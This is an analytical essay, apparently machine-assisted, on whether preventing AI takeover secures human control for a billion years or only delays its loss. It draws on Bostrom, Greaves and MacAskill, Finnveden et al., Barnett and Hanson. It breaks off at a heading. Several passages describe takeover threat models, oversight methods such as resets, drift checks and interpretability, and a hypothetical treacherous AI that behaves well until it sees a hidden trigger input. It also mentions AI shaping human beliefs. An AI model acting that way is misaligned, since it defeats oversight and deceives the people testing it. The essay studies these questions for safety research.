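# Preventing AI takeover: lasting human control or a delay, and what each means for the value of AI safety work

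## The calculation that makes takeover prevention look overwhelmingly valuable

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world against the will of humans, who may or may not survive. AI safety research aims, among other things, to make this less likely. Many people who fund or do such research rank it above curing diseases or relieving poverty. One of their main arguments is that civilisation could last for millions or billions of years. If a takeover would spoil all of that, even a slight cut in its probability seems worth more than any good deed whose effects end within a few generations.

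The argument depends on an assumption about what happens after takeover is prevented. Humans might keep control for as long as civilisation lasts. They might lose it anyway, a century or ten thousand years later, in which case prevention only delayed the loss. Or they might lose it eventually, but only after settling who succeeds them and what those successors care about. The value of AI safety work can differ by many orders of magnitude between these cases.

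### Expected value

The calculation compares actions by their expected value, which *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines as the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a town can spend its money on medicine that will certainly save ten people, or on a flood barrier with a 1% chance of saving five thousand. The medicine has an expected value of 10 lives. The barrier has a higher expected value, 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 lives, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

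The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill apply this to charity. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000 on average, so each $100 saves 0.025 lives. They compare this with the number of people still to come. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gives an example in which humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives per century. Ten million centuries at that rate makes 10¹⁷ lives, and a 0.1% chance of reaching that total gives an expected 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. An action that raised this expected total by one part in a billion would be worth a hundred thousand lives. Greaves and MacAskill conclude from such numbers that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, a view they call strong longtermism.

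### Bostrom's astronomical waste

An older version of the argument works on a larger scale. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could have used to support worthwhile lives. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. A civilisation might draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could run some 10²⁵ simulated minds and the supercluster some 10³⁸. Every century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom gives a smaller figure based on biological humans. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could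 hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom's 10²³ is the number of people alive at one time, because he multiplies people per star by the number of stars and doesn't include a length of time. His figure for lives lost per second fits that reading. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so if each life lasts a century, a constant population of 10²³ comes to roughly 3 × 10¹³ lives per second.

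Later writers have sometimes taken the figure for a grand total. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, sets 10²³ future lives against the eight billion people now alive. If the supercluster stayed full for a billion years, the total would be nearer 10³⁰. The slip does Barnett's case no harm, since he thinks the number has no place in the comparison whatever its size. But it hides something. A standing population becomes a total only when somebody multiplies it by a duration, and duration is much of what people dispute about takeover. Greaves and MacAskill keep the two apart. For a Milky Way settled by biological humans they multiply 10²⁵ lives per century by 10¹¹ centuries and get 10³⁶. (Their rate for one galaxy is a hundred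 times Bostrom's for the whole supercluster, which gives some idea of how loose all these estimates are.)

One might expect Bostrom to conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible. He concludes that safety matters far more than speed, and the reasoning takes two lines. Suppose a civilisation could use the resources of the stars for a billion years, at a steady rate. Starting ten million years late then costs 1% of the total. Raising the chance that the civilisation gets started at all by one percentage point gains 1% of the total. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom values a single percentage point less existential risk at a delay of over ten million years. No delay that anyone could realistically cause comes near that length. (Many authors now use "astronomical waste" for the cost of never expanding, or expanding badly, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical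 waste* points out. Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay.)

The result depends on the moral assumption that the value of lives adds up and shrinks little with distance in time. Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. If none of them will live to enjoy the settled galaxies, sudden extinction would take about forty years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom considers this comparable to world poverty or disease, a very important concern but not a dominating one. If some of them might live that long, the speed of settlement also matters, because people who die of old age before then will miss its benefits.

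### From extinction to takeover

How did an argument about empty galaxies become an argument about AI? Partly through a definition. An existential risk, in the wording of Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, is one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in that paper's catalogue. It stands among the "bangs", or sudden extinctions, with the example of a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem and kills the person who posed it. It stands again among the "shrieks", in which some advanced civilisation does arise but achieves only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. Takeover was on the list from the start, then. The other part of the answer is a judgement about likelihood: for many longtermists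 a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of humans, is by far the most probable cause of human extinction, according to the forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*

Extending the argument from asteroids to AI still requires extra premises. A large enough impact would leave nobody alive, perhaps forever, so the loss would be the entire value of the future. After a takeover, the AI systems would remain, and they might build their own civilisation and spread through the galaxy much as humans might have done. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". The loss is astronomical only if the AI civilisation would be worth much less than the human one and the human one would have lasted. Bostrom's definition already contains both conditions, in the words "drastically" and "permanently". The asteroid meets them almost automatically,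 but for AI they have to be argued for. Greaves and MacAskill seem to recognise the difference, since they discuss superintelligence when considering the choice among long-lasting states other than extinction.

The result depends heavily on this premise. Without it, Barnett weighs the risk to the eight billion people now alive against the lives that faster medical progress would save. He would accept a one-year delay of AI that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in the meantime. Bostrom would accept a delay of ten million years for the same one-point reduction. Both reason by expected value, but the delays they would accept for one point differ by at least a factor of a million, mostly because they expect different things to follow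 the catastrophe. Barnett ends up close to Bostrom's utilitarian who counts only existing people, but he gets there because he expects the future to be full of people either way, not because he dismisses future lives.

Toby Tremlett raised an exception in a comment on Barnett's post. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon and it killed everyone before machines could keep the power stations running, the AI systems would stop too. That would be extinction without a takeover, and the asteroid reasoning would fully apply.

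### The formula

Once a successor civilisation is in the picture, the gain from preventing a takeover is a product of three factors:

**gain = (reduction in takeover probability) × (value difference per year) × (years the difference lasts)**

In symbols, G = Δp × v × L. The value difference v is how much better a year of the human-controlled future is than a year of the AI-controlled one. It can be zero or negative, and if it is negative, prevention does harm. L is the number of years for which the two futures continue to differ.

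Suppose a research programme lowers the probability of takeover by one in a thousand, and a human-controlled year is better by the equivalent of a million lives saved. If L is a billion years, G is 0.001 × 10⁶ × 10⁹ = 10¹², or a trillion lives. If L is a century, G is a hundred thousand lives. That is still an excellent result for a research programme, but a donor could match it with $400 million of bednets at Greaves and MacAskill's price. Matching the trillion would take $4 quadrillion, many times the yearly output of the world economy.

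*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a related but more careful formula. It calculates the value that an action adds through some feature of the world by multiplying the feature's significance (the average value per unit of time over the time the action adds), persistence (how long the feature lasts, given the action) and contingency (the share of that duration due to the action). In the paper's example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It is present in all four periods with the action, but only in the second and third without it. Persistence is therefore 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the action adds. The product is 9, which equals the sum of 1 and 8.

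Suppose the feature is human control. If control lasts L years on average once humans have avoided a takeover, then making a takeover less likely by Δp adds Δp × L expected years of control. This product equals persistence times contingency, and v corresponds to significance. So the simple formula agrees with the careful one as long as the difference between the two futures ends when human control ends. But humans who governed for only two centuries might leave behind laws, values or successors that shape everything afterwards, and then L would have to be far longer than their rule.

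MacAskill and colleagues also warn that the expected value of a product is usually not the product of the expected values. Suppose two cases are equally likely, one with v = 1 and L = 100 and the other with v = 10 and L = 1,000. The average of the two products is 5,050, but multiplying the average v by the average L gives only 3,025. If human control does the most good in the futures where it lasts longest, multiplying the averages undervalues prevention.

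People also disagree about Δp. Barnett thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delaying AI would hardly lower the risk. But his point about what comes after a takeover would hold even if safety work were highly effective. The dispute over whether preventing takeover secures lasting human control or only delays its loss is about v and L.

### Three meanings of human control

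Neither factor means much until it is clear what counts as human control, and the phrase has at least three senses.

In the narrowest sense, human control means that biological humans govern. That control could end without violence or even regret. For example, if everyone chose to become an upload, a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, biological humans would no longer be in charge.

In a wider sense, "human" also includes altered and digital descendants. Greaves and MacAskill use the word for any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, whether or not they are biological or belong to our species, so a galaxy full of uploads would count as human.

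In the widest sense, humans are in control as long as the institutions or machines that steer civilisation act on goals that humans endorse, even if no human takes part in the daily decisions. This sense is probably the most important for v, since the worth of a future depends heavily on the goals that guide it, but it is also the hardest to define. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes "disenfranchisement", in which humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation, from "incapacitation", in which people lose the power to build good lives for themselves. A contented population under AI rule could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. If these people approved of what the machines were doing, they might count as being in control in the widest sense. But Bales notes that AI systems might shape human preferences and beliefs, and an endorsement that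 the machines had produced themselves would be poor evidence of control.

None of these senses requires control to be widely shared or used well. Rule by a single human dictator with an obedient AI army would count as human control under at least the first two.

### The exchange of January and February 2026

The most direct exchange on this question is in the comments under Barnett's post of 26 January 2026. David Denkenberger objected the next day that replacement is only a local disaster if the AI-controlled and human-controlled futures have almost exactly the same value. Barnett answered on 13 February that if prevention only delays an eventual loss of human control, it adds a period of control over Earth that is presumably very brief by astronomical standards, and its expected value falls by orders of magnitude. Denkenberger replied on 18 February that he also thinks humans will probably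 be disempowered eventually, but that even a tiny chance of avoiding this keeps the stakes astronomical if a human-controlled future is significantly better.

Barnett and Denkenberger may mean different things by human control. Barnett's post refers to the time when "biological organisms maintain control over the world", and his reply of 13 February refers to human control without defining it. Denkenberger specifies that the humanity he wants in control is "not necessarily biological humans". Someone could agree with Barnett that biological humans will stop governing within a few centuries and still think that their descendants, or machines acting on goals they would endorse, might govern for a billion years.

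## The case that prevention can secure the long future

Some people take seriously the idea that humans could stay in control for a billion years, even though no government has ever lasted ten thousand. They think that advanced AI could remove the causes that brought past governments down, and that the danger of losing control is greatest while the technology is arriving. If they are right on both counts, the L in the formula is enormous, and preventing a takeover gains all of it.

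### A danger that passes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as humanity's exposure to asteroids, comes with being in a certain condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes with a transition and disappears once the transition is complete. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and Bostrom points out that running twice as fast wouldn't halve the risk.

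The difference between a recurring risk and a one-time risk becomes huge over long periods. If humans faced a 10% risk of losing control every century, they would have a 35% chance of still being in control after a thousand years and about a 1 in 38,000 chance after ten thousand. If they faced that risk only once, their chance would stay at 90% indefinitely.

Bostrom thought the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk, meaning one that ends once the transition is over, at least if it happened quickly. The first such system could permanently determine the outcome. An unfriendly one would stop humans from replacing it or changing its preferences. By the same reasoning, a friendly one could stop anyone from building an unfriendly one later.

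That is only half the argument, because human control must also last long after the transition. Its hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given century if it has lasted until then, has to be close to zero. Even at one in a million per century, human control would last a hundred million years on average, well short of a billion. So the case depends on whether AI could bring the rate close enough to zero.

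### Storing a goal

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to show that prevention could secure the long future. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but doesn't require superintelligence. It argues that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Such an institution would bring about lock-in, meaning that only a few of the many ways the long-run future could have gone would remain likely.

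The institution needs a lasting record of its goal. Spoken traditions change with retelling. Writing lasts better but holds little, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. A stored mind could answer such questions, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. The goal could therefore be quite subtle, such as ensuring that civilisation makes its decisions democratically.

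Computers can keep such a mind intact by storing several copies and correcting any that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of going wrong before the next check. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five, it is wrong about once in 100,000. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies rises, so even a billion years of storage needn't take many copies. Running a program reliably takes somewhat more redundancy. A calculation of w steps needs on the order of w log w steps once the computer repeats its work to catch errors.

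This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every digit in it at once. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could wipe out the record.

### Checking for drift

Error correction doesn't help if a mind changes because it has correctly processed a new experience. An AI that runs anything in the real world has to keep learning. If its goals depend on the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to, learning might change them. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule this out, so they ask how an institution could keep pursuing its original goals even if some of its AI systems stopped doing so.

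Their main method is to store a copy of the original mind. For example, an institution for preserving democracy that has run for fifty thousand years might have to decide whether some new kind of mind should vote. It can start up fresh copies of the mind its founders stored, which have had no chance to drift. It gives each copy the same evidence and arguments separately, in a different order, and then has the copies compare their conclusions. Something has gone wrong if the verdict depends on the order, or if a fresh copy reads a fair summary of an experienced system's plans and concludes that the system has broken a rule the founders never wanted broken.

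For routine work, the institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. Systems that need long experience would work under supervisors that have seen less of the world and can veto anything dangerous. The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises. The testers would be at least as capable as the system under test, so they should notice any clue that might reveal the simulation.

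Some tests are impossible to stage, though. A treacherous system could behave well until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number. It could easily check the factors, but the testers would have practically no way to find them. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising a system closely whenever it meets such an input, and reading its internal computations for signs of bad intent. They think an institution willing to pay for sufficiently transparent AGI could more likely than not build it. Much of the case depends on this forecast, which is about research that nobody has done yet.

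An institution could also keep its AI systems away from any argument that kept changing their conclusions. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and then all technological progress, so that no situation ever arose that its founders hadn't considered. That would make stability much easier, but it would give up the benefits of both. If careful moral reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, institutions that keep reflecting will end up with similar goals whatever they started with, and only those that refuse to reflect can keep different ones.

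### Surviving everyone else

The institution must also survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humans everywhere mainly because dust can block the sun for years and ruin harvests, which AI systems running on nuclear power would not need.

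The institution could defend itself against enemies by building far more loyal AI systems than there are humans or disloyal machines, and could assign one to watch each person if necessary. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that probably matched a human brain in raw computation, and they expect the price to fall a long way. But they think stability would require far less surveillance than that. The institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring weapons of worldwide destruction and from escaping into space to build a rival civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity, since a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single hack that a decentralised one would survive.

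### Why earlier regimes fell

This argument would be easier to believe with an explanation of why nobody has managed anything similar before. Finnveden and colleagues examine the main causes of past instability and ask whether each would still operate.

Foreign powers have ended many regimes, but a world government would have no foreign powers to fear. Invasion ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Spanish and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. No world government has ever existed, but for most of history one was not technically possible.

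Rulers also die, and their successors often want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems don't age. But Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If that is right, dictators usually lose power for other reasons before ageing would remove them, and removing one cause of collapse achieves little while the others remain. The case therefore depends on removing nearly all of them at about the same time.

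New technology has changed values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at technological maturity, once people have invented everything important. They might stop earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival catch up.

An army of loyal AI systems could also prevent coups and revolutions. A coup needs soldiers to join in or at least stand aside, and these systems would do neither. A popular uprising would face the same army.

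Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, gives a similar list and adds that many governments never wanted to freeze their societies. Elected politicians usually try to improve people's lives, and there has always been plenty to improve. He expects this motive to weaken as improvements run out, and some government may then prefer to keep things as they are.

### How long, and how sure

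Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because complete stagnation would be enough. Longer periods are harder. In one or two billion years the sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so the institution would have to move into space. Its colonies could each carry the same stored goals and an agreed method for settling differences when they met. They might also meet aliens as powerful as themselves, though probably not for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They say we should give at least a 20% probability to such a society being feasible.

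They regard the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption as solid. They are less sure that AI systems can be aligned with a goal and kept aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability but have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that this would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself. They don't argue that it will happen. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals its own founders could never change. On the other hand, Finnveden and colleagues suspect that stability might take much less effort than their elaborate precautions suggest. If people stopped dying, technology stopped advancing and no set of values gave its holders an advantage over others, values might stabilize on their own.

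### From ten years to a billion

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes several ways people could hold on to power, or pass on their values, for much longer than they can now. He argues against the view that the effects of present actions wash out, meaning that they fade until the future is the same, in expectation, as it would have been anyway.

Powerful people might never die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might also design their successors. A dictator could create a population that sincerely approved of him, so he would not need to spy on it. Even without a dictator, parents might give all their children the moral views of the day, which could end moral progress if it depends partly on new generations seeing things afresh. People might also modify themselves.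 A religious zealot could make his faith immune to all future evidence, and someone who chose to obey a teacher could make himself want never to lose the desire to obey.

Developments besides technological maturity would also make it harder to dislodge whoever held power. MacAskill expects superintelligent advisers to help rulers avoid many of the mistakes that brought down earlier ones. A single global power would have no competitors. Even with several powers, control could last if territory were much easier to defend than to attack. This might be true of star systems, in which case whoever settled one first could keep it. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies as well, so groups could divide up space soon after advanced AI arrives. The strongest groups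 at the time could hold their shares indefinitely if star systems went to whoever claimed them first, as could the richest groups if the systems were auctioned.

A world government wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. If it could almost guarantee its own survival for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". With each period twice as long as the last, it takes only 27 periods to pass a billion years. A 5% chance of failure per period would give the government a 25% chance of getting through all 27, while a 20% chance of failure would give it only about a 0.25% chance. Its annual risk of failure therefore has to keep falling as the periods lengthen, but it doesn't have to be zero at the start.

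MacAskill expects about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to be resolved this century. That supports the idea that human control could last. But he attributes most of the reduction to events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The same mechanisms could make it matter for billions of years whether the United States or China came to dominate the world. If so, preventing a takeover is one of several ways to influence the very long future, and it loses the special status that the astronomical argument seemed to give it.

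### What the case leaves open

Showing that society could enter a stable state is far from showing that it will. Finnveden and colleagues try to narrow this gap by arguing that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, and stable states don't end, it will eventually be in one. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that rejects lock-in can always choose it later, while one that chooses lock-in may never be able to reverse it.

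But rule by AI systems might also be a stable state. The argument shows that some state will probably become permanent, but not that it will be human control. Suppose that each century humans have a 3% chance of making their control permanent and a 1% chance of losing it permanently. They will then keep control three times out of four. If the chances are swapped, they will lose it three times out of four, and preventing one takeover will usually only delay the loss, by about 2,500 years on average.

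To answer the doubt about motives, MacAskill points out that rulers have nearly always tried to hold on to power and suppress rival beliefs, and argues that immortality would give them a selfish reason to plan for the far future. His examples are better evidence that rulers wanted lasting control than that they could achieve it. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. The Albigensian Crusade did help to wipe out Catharism in Europe, but only after killing about 200,000 people.

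A more serious difficulty is that the scheme assumes aligned AI. Finnveden and colleagues say that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of alignment. The systems needn't be smarter than humans, and they can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster, unaligned competitors. Approximate agreement with the founders' values might be enough. But somebody must still solve this easier problem before unaligned systems take over. If nobody does, Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a continuation of the present world.

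People can avoid a takeover in a given decade by delaying AI, restricting its use or catching a dangerous system in time. These measures might give people time to develop the trustworthy AI systems that lasting control requires, but they would not supply those systems. Even alignment may not be enough. In a paper, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and his co-authors argue that humanity could lose control even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' instructions.

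Permanence could also preserve a tyrant for as long as a democrat, and MacAskill thinks that the people most likely to become world dictators are more prone than most to sadism and psychopathy. He doesn't want to fix his own values forever either. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes his book *What We Owe the Future*, where he says that removing the risk of value lock-in would be better than steering it towards open-minded values. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), he argued that locking in today's best guesses risks perpetuating errors that we can't yet see.

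Prevention could secure the long future without permanently fixing today's decisions. An institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Humans would then secure their right to decide while leaving the decisions themselves open. This is the most attractive version of the case for takeover prevention, since it doesn't require anyone to know today what the next billion years should be like. But the institution would have to tell whether a change of mind came from reflection or manipulation, which is harder than checking whether a system still matches a stored original.

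### Karnofsky and Hanson

Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued, in a series of essays, that AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Robin Hanson criticised him for this, and Karnofsky agreed that lock-in was one of the weakest points in the series. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said he was far from confident in it.

Competition was the difficulty Karnofsky took most seriously. A government with complete control at home can still be attacked from outside, and better technology doesn't obviously change that. He gave three reasons why competition might end anyway. Whoever first automated scientific research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The great powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Settlements in space might also be easier to defend than to attack. These are reasonable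 guesses about technology or politics, but nobody can test them yet, and he claimed only that competition "might or might not" last.

He also argued that the century would be crucial even if it did. It could determine whether the future belongs to governments that keep their societies from changing, to hard-working and aggressive competitors, or to a world that stays free and unpredictable. If lock-in proved impossible, people alive now would still have the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. This argument supports the importance of the century but not the case for lasting human control, because it assumes that humans as we know them will stop running the world.

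In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response to MacAskill's book, Hanson argued that immortality guarantees neither dominance nor stable values. Until recently, people thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, but their values change. Software doesn't die, but it degrades over time. Hanson found only one scenario in the book that might produce permanent rule, in which a single AI rapidly outgrows the rest of the world, and he considers it unlikely. Even then, he said, the winner would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years.

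*AGI and Lock-in* answers part of this well. Besides immortality, Finnveden and colleagues rely on checks designed for AI systems whose values might shift with experience. An AI institution could regularly bring back copies of its original systems to ask whether it has drifted from its goals, which a firm can't do with its founders. The point about software is harder to dismiss. Old programs often fail because the world around them has changed, and a perfect copy fails in the same way. The institution would have to keep updating the systems that do its work while holding its goals fixed, and Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about that part of the plan. They accept the point about aliens, but a billion years is as long as the astronomical argument usually needs.

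In a 2025 essay, MacAskill describes routes to lasting power that don't require a sudden leap by one machine, including treaties that AI systems enforce and star systems that their owners can defend. He also argues that growth could accelerate so sharply that a small lead would become decisive. Hanson would probably see the same problem here, since each route depends on somebody ending competition.

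Hanson doesn't think permanent rule is impossible, though. In *Our Likely Future Filter* he asks what might stop a civilisation like ours from spreading through space, and he mainly suspects a stable, restrictive world government. He expects states to keep growing in reach and competence until one governs the whole planet. It might then forbid anyone to leave, because colonists could come back as dangerous rivals. Once technology had stopped advancing, such a government would only need to keep the control it had. One reader replied that no such government seemed permanent enough to last the half billion years for which Hanson expects Earth to support advanced life.

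If Hanson is right, the institution most capable of keeping humans in control is also the one most likely to stop them from settling other stars. Human control could then last for hundreds of millions of years without the expansion that makes Bostrom's numbers so large.

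## The case that prevention only delays the loss of control

In his exchange with Denkenberger, Barnett objected that the usual calculation compares a universe full of humans with a universe full of AI systems. He thinks it more realistic to compare humans losing control of Earth soon with humans losing it later, in which case prevention gains only the extra period of control.

Suppose a takeover would happen in 2040 and preventing it delays the loss of control until 2540. L is then 500 years instead of a billion, so the gain from prevention is two million times smaller. The value difference v also falls, because Barnett means control over Earth alone. Bostrom's supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time and Earth perhaps 10¹⁰, which cuts the gain by another factor of 10¹³. This larger cut assumes that humans lose control before they settle other stars. If MacAskill is right that people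 could send spacecraft throughout the galaxy soon after advanced AI arrives, 500 years might be plenty of time to start.

In his original post, Barnett also argues that people who want to slow AI down must show that delay would durably put civilisation on a better course, not just that it would keep biological organisms in charge for longer. He calls this an extraordinarily strong claim, partly because he doubts that anyone can forecast so far ahead.

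The same demand applies to takeover prevention, and it seems fair to make it of people who multiply its benefits by a billion years. But the delay view also includes a forecast that humans will eventually lose control. Barnett refers in the post to an "inevitable transition to an AI-controlled world" without explaining what would make it inevitable. Other writers have suggested several causes, which differ a good deal in how likely they make the loss of control and in what would follow it.

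### Competition

Humans could lose control through competition even if no AI system ever disobeyed them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and uses the spread of farming to explain it. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, and larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly all hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers, although nobody had decided that humanity should take up farming.

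In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines competition doing something similar to minds. Some people upload themselves, make many copies and outsource parts of their thinking. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and eventually an executive module that studies the upload's goals and runs its life. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves gradually lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result could be a very productive economy in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth. In a milder version, the workers are still conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because love, games and music no longer help anyone compete.

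Modern life doesn't look much like this. People use contraception, and very few men donate as much sperm as they can. Bostrom attributes this to human desires, which evolved under older conditions and haven't caught up, and to biology, which keeps reproduction slow. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double within days. Even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed. An exponentially growing population would grow faster than that, and incomes would fall back towards subsistence. Assadi, citing Hanson, also suggests that the present age of plenty may be brief. He adds that rapid technological change may be hiding the effects of selection, since it keeps changing which practices are advantageous before any of them can become dominant.

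AI systems could go through the same process without any uploads. A firm that tells its AI never to break the law gives up opportunities open to a rival whose AI only has to avoid getting caught. If the rival earns more, others will copy it. New versions of software can appear within hours, so selection could work far faster than it does on animals. Even if a careful developer builds well-behaved systems, those systems could lose the market.

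Assadi names three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Without one, the leading powers might agree not to use such practices, an arrangement he calls strong multilateral coordination. If they couldn't agree, a strong advantage of defence over attack might still let each group ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

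He illustrates these conditions with examples. Industrialisation took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar jump could take a country from 15% to 95%, perhaps enough to conquer the rest. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing without outside enforcement by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life as long as farmers couldn't reach them.

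Future technology might make agreements easier to enforce, for instance if rivals jointly built robots to police a treaty. But each side would have to trust the other's engineers. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote code for nuclear inspections that looked harmless but would have accepted something as a warhead even if it contained hardly any fissile material.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound:

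**P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)**

Someone who puts each factor at 50% should believe that an evolutionary future has at least a 12.5% chance. Assadi wants to show that the possibility is hard to dismiss. But it is also hard to be sure of such a future using this formula, because the three factors must average about 99.7% for the bound to reach 99%.

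The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a condition might hold for a while and then fail. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of Earth's habitable future. So competition is almost certain to end human control only if every safeguard eventually fails, since a single lasting one would be enough to keep humans in control. Neither Assadi nor Bostrom claims to know which will happen. Assadi says it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future, and Bostrom says we have no strong reason either for or against expecting evolution to take the course he fears.

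Bostrom is stricter than Assadi about what remedy would work. He thinks only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could reliably control evolution. A smaller power could tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise minds that enjoy life, but it would fall behind powers that cared only about output. He thinks some less efficient minds might still survive without a singleton, for example by joining a winning coalition whose members had permanently bound themselves to protect one another.

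### Patient competitors

The best reply to the competition argument is that people can postpone doing what they value until the competition is over. Assadi traces it to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012 and later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

Two civilisations might start settling the same empty universe, one to fill it with people leading happy lives and the other only to expand as fast as possible. The first could almost keep up with the second, because it could put off devoting any resources to happiness until there was no more territory to claim. Its probes would only have to carry an extra instruction about what to do afterwards, a minute addition to the technical and astronomical data that any probe needs. If the instruction slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years, which is less than four days' travel at nearly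 the speed of light.

The patient civilisation gets close to half of the territory despite this handicap, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach and so makes the race finite. Over an unlimited distance, the handicap would eventually matter.

Patience wouldn't help if the probes' goals changed on the way, so the reply depends on the error-correction and checking methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe. It also requires settlers to be able to defend a star system after they stop expanding. If attack is easier than defense, they may have to keep putting all their resources into weapons. Bostrom's outsourcers are a harder case than the probes, because a mind that gives up consciousness to compete may not keep any wish to restore it.

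Still, the reply greatly weakens the claim that competition must destroy whatever doesn't help to win it. A goal that would take many resources to pursue puts an agent at very little disadvantage as long as the agent postpones acting on it. The loss would be nearly certain only if competition eliminated even agents that postpone acting on such goals, or corrupted the goals before the agents acted on them.

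### Gradual disempowerment

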